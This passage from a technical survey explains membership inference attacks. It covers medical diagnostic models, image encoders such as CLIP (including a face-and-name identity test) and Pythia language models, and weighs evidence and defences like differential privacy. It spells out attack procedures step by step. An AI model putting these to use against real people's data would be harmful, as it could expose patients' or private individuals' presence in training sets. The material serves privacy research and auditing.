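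The developer can't tell from a single example whether it represents a rare type that will appear again or is just a labelling mistake. The most accurate strategy is therefore to fit all such examples, including some that turn out to be useless. But if a model gets a lone example right only because it trained on it, an attacker can use the model's output to tell that the example was in the training data.

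Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. The argument is convincing for cases unlike any others in the data, but a given model may expose patients more than its accuracy requires. Feldman's argument requires only that the model classify rare cases correctly, while LiRA also exploits unnecessarily high confidence in cases the model would have classified correctly anyway.

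Askari and Golnari provide evidence that much of the exposure can be avoided. They used RAD-DINO, an existing model that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on top of it. These results come from one set of runs on CheXpert.

| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC on new patients | Attack AUC over all records | Patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
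| Small neural network, 5 training passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Small neural network, 30 training passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The extra 25 passes exposed more than half of the patients and did not improve diagnosis. On a second X-ray dataset, though, shorter training with a different encoder lowered the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. Askari and Golnari tested only the classifier, not what RAD-DINO might reveal about the CheXpert images it had been trained on.

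### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in each dataset and compared each group's share of those records with its share of the whole dataset. This analysis counts records rather than patients, so taking the maximum over a patient's records does not affect it. The last column below converts their figures into the chance that a record from each group is in the top 1%. If exposure were unrelated to group, that chance would be 1% for every group.

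| Dataset | Group | Change from expected number | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | +126% | 2.3% |
| EMBED | Benign tumour finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
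| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| EMBED | Finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |

Even in the last group, about 87% of the records fell outside the top 1%. The top 1% is also ranked within each dataset, so it shows who is most exposed there but not how easily an attacker could identify them.

The mammogram models predicted only breast density and never received information about tumours. Mammograms with suspicious findings were still far more exposed, presumably because they look different from the healthy ones that make up most of the dataset. Across the datasets, the groups most over-represented among exposed records mostly contributed less than 20% of all records. But the link between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate, so size explains part of the pattern. Some groups also differ in other ways, and the results by race in EMBED probably reflect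 differences in breast density.

Askari and Golnari found little evidence that patients are easier to single out because models pick up their race, sex or age from the image. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, a patient's exposure was almost unrelated to how clearly the encoder's output showed their demographics. Removing most of the demographic information that a linear model could read hardly changed the attack's AUC. Patients with several findings, rare findings or few similar X-rays in the data tended to be more exposed, but these features left most of the variation in exposure unexplained.

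This suggests that small groups are more exposed because their records are more often unusual for the dataset. Knolle and colleagues worry about a vicious circle in which people from minority groups trust medical AI less, contribute less data, and so become even rarer in the training sets.

### What an outsider could do

An outsider doesn't have the auditor's 200 models or know whose data the target model was trained on. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georgios Kaissis, one of the senior researchers, suggests that such an attacker might reach the model through a hospital network and get the person's record through a cyberattack.

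An outsider may also not know which label the developer used in training. Software extracted CheXpert's labels from written reports, which introduces some mistakes. A mislabelled X-ray may be among the easiest for an auditor to detect, as with Aerni and colleagues' "trucks". But an outsider who had the X-ray and the correct diagnosis would check the model's confidence in that diagnosis instead of the mistaken label used in training, unless they also tried other labels.

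Knolle and colleagues tried one attack without these advantages. They targeted two chest X-ray models that anyone can download from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single comparison model, trained on the Spanish X-ray collection PadChest and taken from the same library, so they did not need to train any models or use a graphics processor. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

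These numbers are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. For the CheXpert model, the members were 25,000 CheXpert X-rays from Stanford and the non-members were 25,000 MIMIC-CXR X-rays from Boston. For the other model, the roles were reversed. As in Humphries and colleagues' hospital example, the attack may be detecting which hospital an X-ray came from rather than whether it was used in training. Reversing the roles shows that the results aren't just due to one hospital's X-rays being easier for every model, but each model could still perform better on X-rays from its own hospital, even those it wasn't trained on.

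In the ClinicalBERT study, a simple loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.66 on single notes when the non-members came from the same hospital data, and 0.81 when they came from another collection. The same change raised its patient-level AUC from 0.92 to 1.00.

Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't comparable with their main audit, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources. That is true of an attacker who has X-rays of unknown origin. But someone who stole a file from Stanford would already know the hospital, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attack can separate Stanford patients in the training data from those left out.

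An attacker may also have only part of a record. The emergency models used 64 pieces of information about each visit. Knolle and colleagues kept 20 that an outsider could plausibly learn, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, and set the rest to zero. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the 12 leads. The attack generally weakened, but some patients still had high scores.

As with the Texas hospital records, an attacker who already has a patient's complete file may have little left to learn. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training data were de-identified. It proposes that a model should fail the test only if the information needed for a successful attack singles out one person, as a unique diagnosis would.

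An attacker may sometimes not need a training record. The follow-up by Knolle and colleagues found that training on a patient's old records can change a model's predictions on that patient's later ones, in a few cases more than 25 years later. This effect was much rarer than the effect on the training records. On the emergency data, it was statistically significant for 2.3% of later records with the random forest and 0.1% with the neural network.

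A model's memorization of patient records can also do harm without an attacker. In simulated use, models were more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose earlier records, which didn't show the condition, had been in the training data. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest.

Most of the seven datasets cover broad groups, such as everyone who visited one emergency department, and none was limited to patients with a single disease. The audit therefore doesn't show how common such exposure is in models trained only on patients with one disease, where membership would reveal the most.

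### Protecting records or protecting patients

Knolle and colleagues also trained models on PTB-XL and EMBED with differential privacy. Smaller values of ε lowered the risk for all patients. But with ε at 1, some patients' scores exceeded the maximum the guarantee allows for a single record. The guarantee applied to each record separately, and many patients had contributed several.

The follow-up compared the two kinds of guarantee on electrocardiograms. With protection for each record, significant changes in predictions remained common even with ε at 1. With protection for each patient, predictions changed significantly for at most two later records in one dataset and none in the other, even with ε at 1,000. The researchers obtained this protection by keeping only one training record per patient, so some of the loss in diagnostic performance came from discarding data.

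Differential privacy with a large ε may still be useful in practice. Aerni and colleagues trained models with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. On CIFAR-10, this protected the most exposed records better than any of the five other defences, with similar accuracy. Knolle noted in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals have not widely adopted differential privacy.

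### What European regulators ask for

In Europe, the result of a membership test can help decide whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. Under Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in December 2024, an AI model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain them through queries. EDPB slides (2025) list resistance to membership inference, and to attacks that reconstruct or extract data, among the evidence that regulators can consider.

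France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives practical guidance on this in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers who train a model on personal data must analyse whether it is anonymous, and in most cases the analysis must include attack test results. The risk of re-identifying someone must be "insignificant", but the CNIL leaves it to judgement what meets that standard. It recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones, and warns that resistance to one type of attack is little evidence of resistance to another.

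The CNIL treats rare records as a warning sign. In one example from its guidance, a model predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits, and some areas have few patients in the data. The CNIL considers this enough to require attack tests, because an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those patients has lung cancer. This fits Knolle and colleagues' findings, although the CNIL does not ask for a separate score for each patient.

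As one remedy, the guidance suggests removing rare records or merging them into broader groups. If Feldman is right, this could make the model worse for future patients with the same rare conditions. Differential privacy, which the guidance also recommends, can have a similar effect.

Running these tests takes skill and computing power that many developers lack. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes an 18-month project to build a shared software library for the tests, which the CNIL and three partners, including France's cybersecurity agency, announced in June 2025. A call for volunteers followed in early 2026, with the library's release planned for that autumn. In the application form in its *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the CNIL asks organisations whether they could supply shadow models along with the model under test and, if not, what prevents them. An audit like Knolle and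 colleagues' would need 200 models for each dataset.

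## Image encoders and CLIP: membership without class predictions

Askari and Golnari did not attack RAD-DINO directly. It is an *encoder*, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Other programs can use the embedding to classify the image or find similar ones. A few organisations train large encoders and many others build on them, so one encoder's training data may cover far more people than a typical classifier's.

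Most of the attacks described so far need a class prediction, which an embedding does not contain. The loss threshold and LiRA use the probability of the correct label, and label-only attacks use the predicted class. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested existing attacks on encoders anyway. When the embedding was treated as a list of class probabilities, the attack was right about 50% of the time. The paper also trained classifiers on top of the encoders and attacked those in three ways, but accuracy on the encoders' training images was only 47% to 55%.

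### What contrastive training leaves behind

Many image encoders learn by *contrastive training*, which needs no labels. At each step, the training program makes two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It then adjusts the encoder so that copies of the same image get similar embeddings and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss for one copy is:

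loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + sum of e^(r/τ) over the other images) )

Here s is the copy's similarity to the other copy of the same image, each r is its similarity to a different image, and τ (tau) is a setting that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.1 and there is one different image, with a similarity of 0.3, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss from about 0.13 to 0.002.

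An attacker can't calculate this loss exactly without knowing which other images were in the comparison, but can measure s. If the encoder has overfitted, copies of a training image will have embeddings more similar to each other than copies of a new image will.

### EncoderMI step by step

The attack that Liu and colleagues designed needs only black-box access:

1. The attacker collects 20,000 images and trains a shadow encoder on half of them.
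2. For each of the 20,000 images, the attacker makes ten altered copies, gets their embeddings from the shadow encoder, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. Ten copies give 45 similarities.
3. The attacker labels each group of 45 "in" or "out" and uses the groups to build an attack classifier.
4. The attacker makes ten copies of the image in question, submits them to the target encoder, and gives the resulting 45 similarities to the attack classifier.

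The classifier has three versions. The *vector* version sorts the similarities from highest to lowest and passes them to a small neural network. The *set* version uses a network that ignores their order. The *threshold* version averages them and predicts "member" if the average reaches the cut-off that worked best on the shadow encoder.

An attacker may know all, some or none of three things about the target: the population its training images came from, its architecture, and its training method. Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations. When attackers lacked one of these, they used a substitute, such as images from another collection or SimCLR in place of the target's training method, MoCo.

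Each target encoder was trained on 10,000 images, and the test used those images and 10,000 non-members. STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet are standard image collections, like CIFAR-10. The table shows the vector version, which usually did best.

| Images | What the attacker knows | Accuracy | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None of the three | 86.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 91.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
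| STL10 | None of the three | 81.9% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| STL10 | All three | 90.1% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None of the three | 88.7% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All three | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Averaging the similarities worked almost as well, with accuracies of 87%, 89% and 94% for an attacker who knew all three things. On STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, knowing the training method helped more than knowing either of the other two.

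These are strong results, but the encoders were trained for 1,600 passes over only 10,000 images, which encourages overfitting. The attack weakened with more training images. It also produced many false positives. The precision and TPR for the best-informed attacker imply an FPR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on Tiny-ImageNet. If only 1% of the tested images were members, about 8% of the images flagged as members on CIFAR-10 and 22% of those on Tiny-ImageNet would be members.

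Another weakness of the STL10 test is that its members came from the collection's unlabelled images, which cover a wider range of subjects than the labelled images used as non-members. This difference could have made the attack look better or worse than it was.

### The test on OpenAI's CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moves each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. The embeddings of altered copies of an image all move towards the same caption's embedding, so they should end up close to each other.

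OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so Liu and colleagues had no confirmed members. Because OpenAI had used popular search terms to gather its data, they searched Google for 100 everyday words, such as "clock" and "bus", and collected 1,000 images as "potential members". For non-members, they collected another 2,000 images and joined them side by side in pairs, producing 1,000 pictures that CLIP could not have trained on. They built a second test set in the same way from Flickr.

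The attack's accuracy was between 66% and 75%, depending on the test set, the version of the attack and the shadow images. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP is overfitted, but the joined pictures could explain it more simply. One random crop of such a picture may show mostly a clock and another mostly a bus, so their embeddings will differ more than those of two crops of an ordinary photo. An encoder trained on none of these images could give the same result. Liu and colleagues did not check this by running the attack on such an encoder.

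### Stopping training early

During training on CIFAR-10, the average similarity between copies rose for members and fell for non-members. Liu and colleagues therefore tried stopping training early, which made both the attack and classifiers built on the encoder less accurate. In Askari and Golnari's main X-ray experiment, extra training passes exposed patients without making the classifier more accurate, but those passes trained only the classifier, not the encoder.

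Encoders trained with fewer of the alterations that the attacker used were less exposed to the attack, but classifiers built on them were also less accurate.

### Using the embedding itself

EncoderMI uses embeddings only to compare copies of an image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, found that a single embedding can be enough. In an encoder they trained with the second version of MoCo, members' embeddings were shorter on average than non-members'. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

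length = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

In LpLA, the attacker fits one normal curve to the lengths of known members' embeddings and another to those of non-members. The attacker labels an image a member if the first curve is higher at the length of its embedding. LpLA resembles LiRA but uses the same two curves for every image, so it wrongly flags non-members whose embeddings happen to be short. It needs one query per image instead of ten and no shadow encoder, but the attacker must already know some members (2,000 in the main tests).

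The researchers trained encoders on 20,000 images with each of the three versions of MoCo. The table gives attack accuracy against one type of network, ResNet-50, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Images | Training method | EncoderMI | LpLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v1 | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v3 | 96.0% | 90.7% |
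| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v1 | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v3 | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MoCo v1 | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MoCo v2 | 58.3% | 76.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MoCo v3 | 96.5% | 98.2% |

The MoCo v1 results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who used the same method and reported an accuracy of 91.4% on CIFAR-10. The later encoders were trained on twice as many images, and other settings differed, but none of this clearly explains a drop to chance. How much an encoder leaks seems to depend on training details that neither study isolated.

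Sun and colleagues conclude that better encoders leak more. They measured how good an encoder was by classifying each new image from the labels of the 20 training images with the closest embeddings. These are their CIFAR-100 results for two smaller networks, using the most accurate of three attacks in each case (LpLA was not among them).

| Network | Training method | Accuracy on new images | Best attack's accuracy |
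|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v1 | 42.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v2 | 52.3% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v3 | 52.1% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo v3 | 56.2% | 78.8% |

More useful encoders generally leak more, but usefulness and leakage can each rise without the other. With ViT-Small, moving from v1 to v2 improved accuracy on new images by 9 percentage points and did not help the attacks. The attacks did get stronger when ResNet-18 moved from v2 to v3, although the encoder became no more useful. The versions differ in several ways, including their extra layers and their loss, so it's unclear from this comparison which change caused the leak.

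Sun and colleagues also tried LpLA on two encoders released by the MoCo team. Its accuracy was 61% and 69% with the usual measure of length, and up to 78% with another. But the members were photos from ImageNet and the non-members were tiny pictures from CIFAR-100, so the attack may have been detecting the type of picture rather than membership.

### Text embeddings

*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) had already used similarity to attack text embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of nearby words, or of consecutive sentences, more similar. For a run of five words, the attack averages the cosine similarities between the middle word and the other four, and classifies the run as a member if the average is high. On models trained on Wikipedia, the attack's advantage was below 0.1 when the middle word was common and about 0.3 when it was rare. For pairs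 of neighbouring sentences from books, the advantage stayed below 0.1. Averaging over many sentences from one book raised it to as much as 0.3 for books with unusual wording, but the attacker needed some known members and non-members to reach that figure.

An attacker may not need to see the embeddings. Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021) report in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* that the leak persists in text classifiers and text generators built on word embeddings. Liu and colleagues found almost no such leak in their image classifiers, but failed attacks are weak evidence that no leak exists.

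### Matching an image with its caption

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, so another test is to check how well an image matches its own caption. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, flag a pair as a member if the cosine similarity between its image and caption embeddings is above a cut-off. They attacked public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images from the web. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79, but at an FPR of 1% the attack found only 5% to 8% of the members.

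A stronger attack uses pairs that the attacker knows are non-members, such as images posted after the model's release. The attacker marks other pairs with unusually high similarity as probable members, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. This raised the TPR to between 72% and 76% at the same FPR. However, the members came from LAION, while the non-members, including those known to the attacker, came from three other collections. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise which collection a pair came from.

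*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how easily this can happen with LAION-MI, a test set whose creators had tried to match members and non-members by translating the non-members' captions into English and filtering the images. A rule that used only short strings of characters in the captions, and no model, found 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%. The best published attack, which used a model, found 2.5%. One difference between the groups was a special kind of space that appeared in 0.3% of members' captions but never in the translated ones.

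Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on CLIP models trained on random subsets of the DataComp collection. Researchers can then draw non-members from the unused data, as long as they apply any filtering equally to members and non-members.

### Does CLIP know a person's face?

To test whether a single image or image-caption pair was used in training, an attacker needs that exact record. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) test whether CLIP was trained on any captioned photos of a particular person. Their *identity inference attack* needs the person's name and some photos, which don't have to be the ones used in training. This makes it close to the harder person-level test described by Salem and colleagues, in which the attacker has none of the exact records.

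1. The attacker collects up to 30 photos of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the person's own.
2. The attacker puts every name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. This makes 21,000 captions.
3. For each photo and template, the attacker finds the name whose caption has the embedding most similar to the photo's.
4. For each template, the attacker takes the name that came first for the most photos.
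5. If this is the person's real name for at least one of the 21 templates, the attacker concludes that the training data included the person.

#### Celebrities in LAION

The researchers first attacked three public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They needed people who were not in the data for comparison, but all 507 American and other well-known actors they looked up appeared in its captions. They then added 18 European celebrities, eight of whom did not appear. To avoid testing only very famous people, they kept only members whose names appeared fewer than 300 times, which left 144 members and eight non-members.

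With 30 photos per person, the attack found at least 69% of the members and wrongly flagged none of the eight non-members. It worked better against larger models. Against the largest model, it found about 60% of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times in the 400 million images.

The false positive rate of 0% is weak evidence because it was measured on only eight people. If the true rate were 30%, a test on eight people would still produce no false positives about 6% of the time. The reported accuracy of over 70% is even less informative, since calling everyone a member would have been right 95% of the time.

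#### The controlled test

The second experiment is much better evidence. The researchers trained their own CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 2.8 million captioned images whose creators had replaced people's names with general words such as "actor". They used face recognition to pick 200 celebrities who seemed to appear least in the collection, then added captioned photos of 100 of them to the training data and left out the other 100. Across 18 models, they varied the type of network and the number of photos per person, from 1 to 75.

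With 75 photos per person, the attack found over 95% of members and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of non-members. With ten photos, it found about two-thirds of members. With a single photo among 2.8 million images, it found 24.9% of members for one type of network, and results for the others were similar. The models were much less capable than the public ones, classifying only 14% to 21% of ImageNet images correctly, so an encoder doesn't have to be very good to leak membership.

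With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1.8%, about 98% of accusations are correct if half the people tested are members, but only about 35% are correct if 1% are members.

#### Could fame or other photos explain a hit?

Everyone in both experiments was a public figure, partly because the researchers did not want to expose private people. Fame alone can't explain the results of the controlled test, because all 200 people were celebrities and the attack rarely flagged those whose captioned photos had been left out. But fame affects how many photos of a person are online. Neither experiment tested private people with one or two captioned photos in a collection the size of LAION. The closest result is the 24.9%, from a collection about 140 times smaller.

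A hit can easily come from photos other than the ones tested, and the attack is designed to allow for this. A hit suggests that the training data paired the person's face with their name somewhere, perhaps on a news site, on an employer's web page or in a friend's post. That may be enough for someone who wants to ask a company about their personal data, but it would not help a photographer prove that the company had used a particular picture.

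A negative result doesn't show that the person was absent from the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues identified members of LAION by searching for names in captions, so they would have counted someone whose photos appeared without their name as a non-member. The attack would probably miss such a person too.

Common names cause another problem, because the captions may refer to many different people and the encoder may have linked the name to someone else's face. The researchers assumed that celebrities' names were distinctive enough for a caption search.

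False accusations are also more likely than Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest, because photos of one person look alike and an encoder may favour the same name for all of them. They reason that a false hit would require picking the right name out of 1,000 by luck for photo after photo. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) likewise argues that false positives are highly unlikely because CLIP can't name someone it did not train on. But if an encoder chose the same name for every photo of a person, and every name were equally likely, each template would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false hit. The chance across all 21 templates would be up to 2.1%, close to the highest rate in the controlled test.

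The researchers made the other names on the list by combining common American first names and surnames. If an encoder associates a face with a particular country, a foreign name could stand out on such a list even though the person was not in the data. The attack did not flag any of the eight European non-members, but a careful tester would use other names from the same background as the person being tested.

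The test also requires people to send photos of their face to the model they are worried about. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, propose a method that avoids this by starting from text about the person. It repeatedly searches for a matching image or audio embedding from different random starting points, then measures how closely the results match the text and how much they vary.

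### Comparing scores between encoders and classifiers

The raw signals from encoders and classifiers can't be compared. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two copies of an image doesn't correspond to any particular classifier confidence, and even two encoders may give very different similarities for the same image. An encoder also has no training or test accuracy of its own, so it has no generalisation gap in the sense used for classifiers.

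TPR, FPR, AUC, advantage and balanced accuracy mean the same thing for encoders and classifiers, because they depend only on which records the attack gets right. For example, Song and Raghunathan's advantage of 0.3 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 65%, which can be compared with LiRA's 63.8% on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Precision and ordinary accuracy are comparable only if the tests contain the same share of members, so the accuracy figures for celebrities in LAION can't be compared with these results.

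Even results on the same measure don't show whether encoders or classifiers leak more. EncoderMI's 91.4% on CIFAR-10 is far above LiRA's 63.8%, but its targets trained on 10,000 images and LiRA's on 25,000, with different networks and training methods. A fair comparison would train an encoder and a classifier on the same random half of a dataset and give both attackers the same knowledge. The two models would also need comparable accuracy on new images, which could be measured for the encoder by building a classifier on top of it.

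These attacks are hard to compare with LiRA at very low false-positive rates, where LiRA found 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues don't report results at a fixed low FPR. Sun and colleagues list a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, but their figures don't seem to come from a strict cut-off. Wherever they also give the precision, the listed TPR matches 0.1% multiplied by the ratio of TPR to FPR at the attack's ordinary cut-off. For example, a precision of 74.4% with equal numbers of members and non-members means a ratio of 2.9, and the listed TPR is 0.29%. A program would produce these figures if it drew a straight line from the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve to the single point for the ordinary cut-off. That would explain how an attack with 98.2% accuracy could appear to find only 3.3% of members, when the true figure could be much higher.

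The identity inference results should be compared separately because they count people rather than images. A TPR of 95% for people with 75 captioned photos each means that the attack identified 95% of those people as being in the training data, not 95% of their photos. This figure also isn't comparable with Knolle and colleagues' patient-level AUC, which compares different models on one patient's records.

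## Pythia and the Pile: attacks near chance and misleading benchmarks

An attacker can learn more from a language model than from an encoder. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An attacker who can see these probabilities can check how well the model predicted each token of a passage. Most studies in this area target *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns from a huge collection of general text.

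Most attacks on pretrained language models use only the target model, or the target and one other public model, because pretraining shadow models for LiRA would take a great deal of compute.

### Scoring a passage of text

The simplest attack is the loss threshold again. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is an average:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. As with images, a low loss may only mean that the record is easy to predict, as a standard licence notice is.

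One correction divides the loss by the passage's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a common program. Repetitive text compresses well, which raises its score. For example, a repetitive passage with a loss of 1.0 that compresses to 100 bytes scores 0.010, while an ordinary passage with a loss of 2.0 that compresses to 250 bytes scores 0.008. The attacker would suspect the ordinary passage first because its score is lower, despite its higher loss.

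Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed *Min-K%*, which uses only the tokens that the model predicted worst. They reason that an unseen passage usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, and that a passage from the training data is less likely to. The score is:

Min-K% = (sum of log p over the E least probable tokens) / E

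E is k% of the passage's tokens, and Shi and colleagues set k to 20. A score closer to zero suggests a member. Here are two passages of five tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Passage | Probabilities of the five tokens | Loss | Min-K%, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.60, 0.02 | 1.09 | −3.91 |
| B | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 | 1.08 | −1.20 |

Since 20% of five tokens is one token, the score is the logarithm of the lowest probability, which is log 0.02 = −3.91 for A and log 0.30 = −1.20 for B. The loss threshold barely separates the passages, but Min-K% clearly marks B as the likelier member. With k at 40, passage A's score would be the average over its two least likely tokens, (−3.91 − 0.69) / 2 = −2.30.

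*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the Min-K% attack tends to misclassify an unseen passage made up of common words as a member, because the passage may contain no improbable tokens.

Two other attacks estimate how hard a passage is to predict in general and subtract that estimate from the target model's loss on the passage. The *reference attack* uses the loss of a second language model, the reference model, on the same passage. The *neighbourhood attack* uses the target model's average loss on slightly altered copies of the passage.

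### Members and non-members from one collection

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested these five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from many sources. Its creators had set aside a random part for testing, so the researchers could draw members and non-members from the same collection.

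They attacked models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After removing non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, they took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources and cut every passage to at most 200 words. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model, whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data.

| Source | Loss | Loss / compressed size | Min-K% | Neighbourhood | Reference |
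|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Web pages | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Maths exercises | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GitHub code | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
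| Whole Pile | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 against any model, except on GitHub code. The attacks did slightly better against larger models. Across the full Pile, the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.51 against the model with 160 million parameters to 0.56 against the one with 12 billion.

Duan and colleagues describe most of these results as near random, which is fair for the first four attacks. The reference attack's 0.58 is too high to be luck with 2,000 passages, but far too weak to support an accusation. The researchers also chose the best of several reference models, which an attacker without known members could not do. Most of the other reference models worked poorly. A good reference model should have trained on similar text but not the same text, but developers who all collect text from the web end up with overlapping data.

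The GitHub scores are misleading. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate the same GitHub members and non-members using only word counts and no language model. Its AUC was 0.68, about the same as the attacks'. Code files share so much text that removing the non-members that overlapped with members had left mostly unusual files. On GitHub files taken straight from the Pile's random split, the word counts gave an AUC of only 0.51.

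### Few passes over a lot of text

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. One is that pretraining covers an enormous amount of text only about once, so each passage has little effect on the model. By contrast, the small GPT-2 model in the original LiRA experiments was trained on each sentence 20 times.

They tested the effect of the amount of training data by attacking *checkpoints*, copies of Pythia saved during training. At each checkpoint, they used members from the latest 100 training steps, so that the model had little time to forget them, and the same set of non-members. The reference attack began near chance, improved quickly over the first few thousand steps, and then slowly weakened as the model trained on more text.

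As Pythia trained on more text, its learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, fell for most of the run. Shi and colleagues found in a controlled test that a lower learning rate makes training text harder to detect.

To test repetition, Duan and colleagues used models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens of web text, counting repeats. Some were trained on all of their text once, and others on a smaller dataset repeated up to 14 times. The attacks improved steadily with the number of passes. But 14 passes meant only about 4 billion distinct tokens, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a smaller dataset.

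### Near-copies among the non-members

The other explanation is that many non-members are partly in the training data. Web pages quote each other, and papers in one field use the same stock phrases. Duan and colleagues measured this overlap as the average share of a non-member's seven-word sequences that also appear in the training data. It was 41% for PubMed Central and 77% for GitHub. For Wikipedia, they give 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another.

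They then replaced the non-members with ones whose overlap was at most 20%, and the attacks improved greatly. The table shows the loss attack's AUC against the largest model before and after this change. The last column gives the AUC of the word-count classifier that Meeus and colleagues ran on the low-overlap sets.

| Source | Loss attack, original non-members | Loss attack, low-overlap non-members | Word counts, low-overlap non-members |
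|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Web pages | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GitHub code | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

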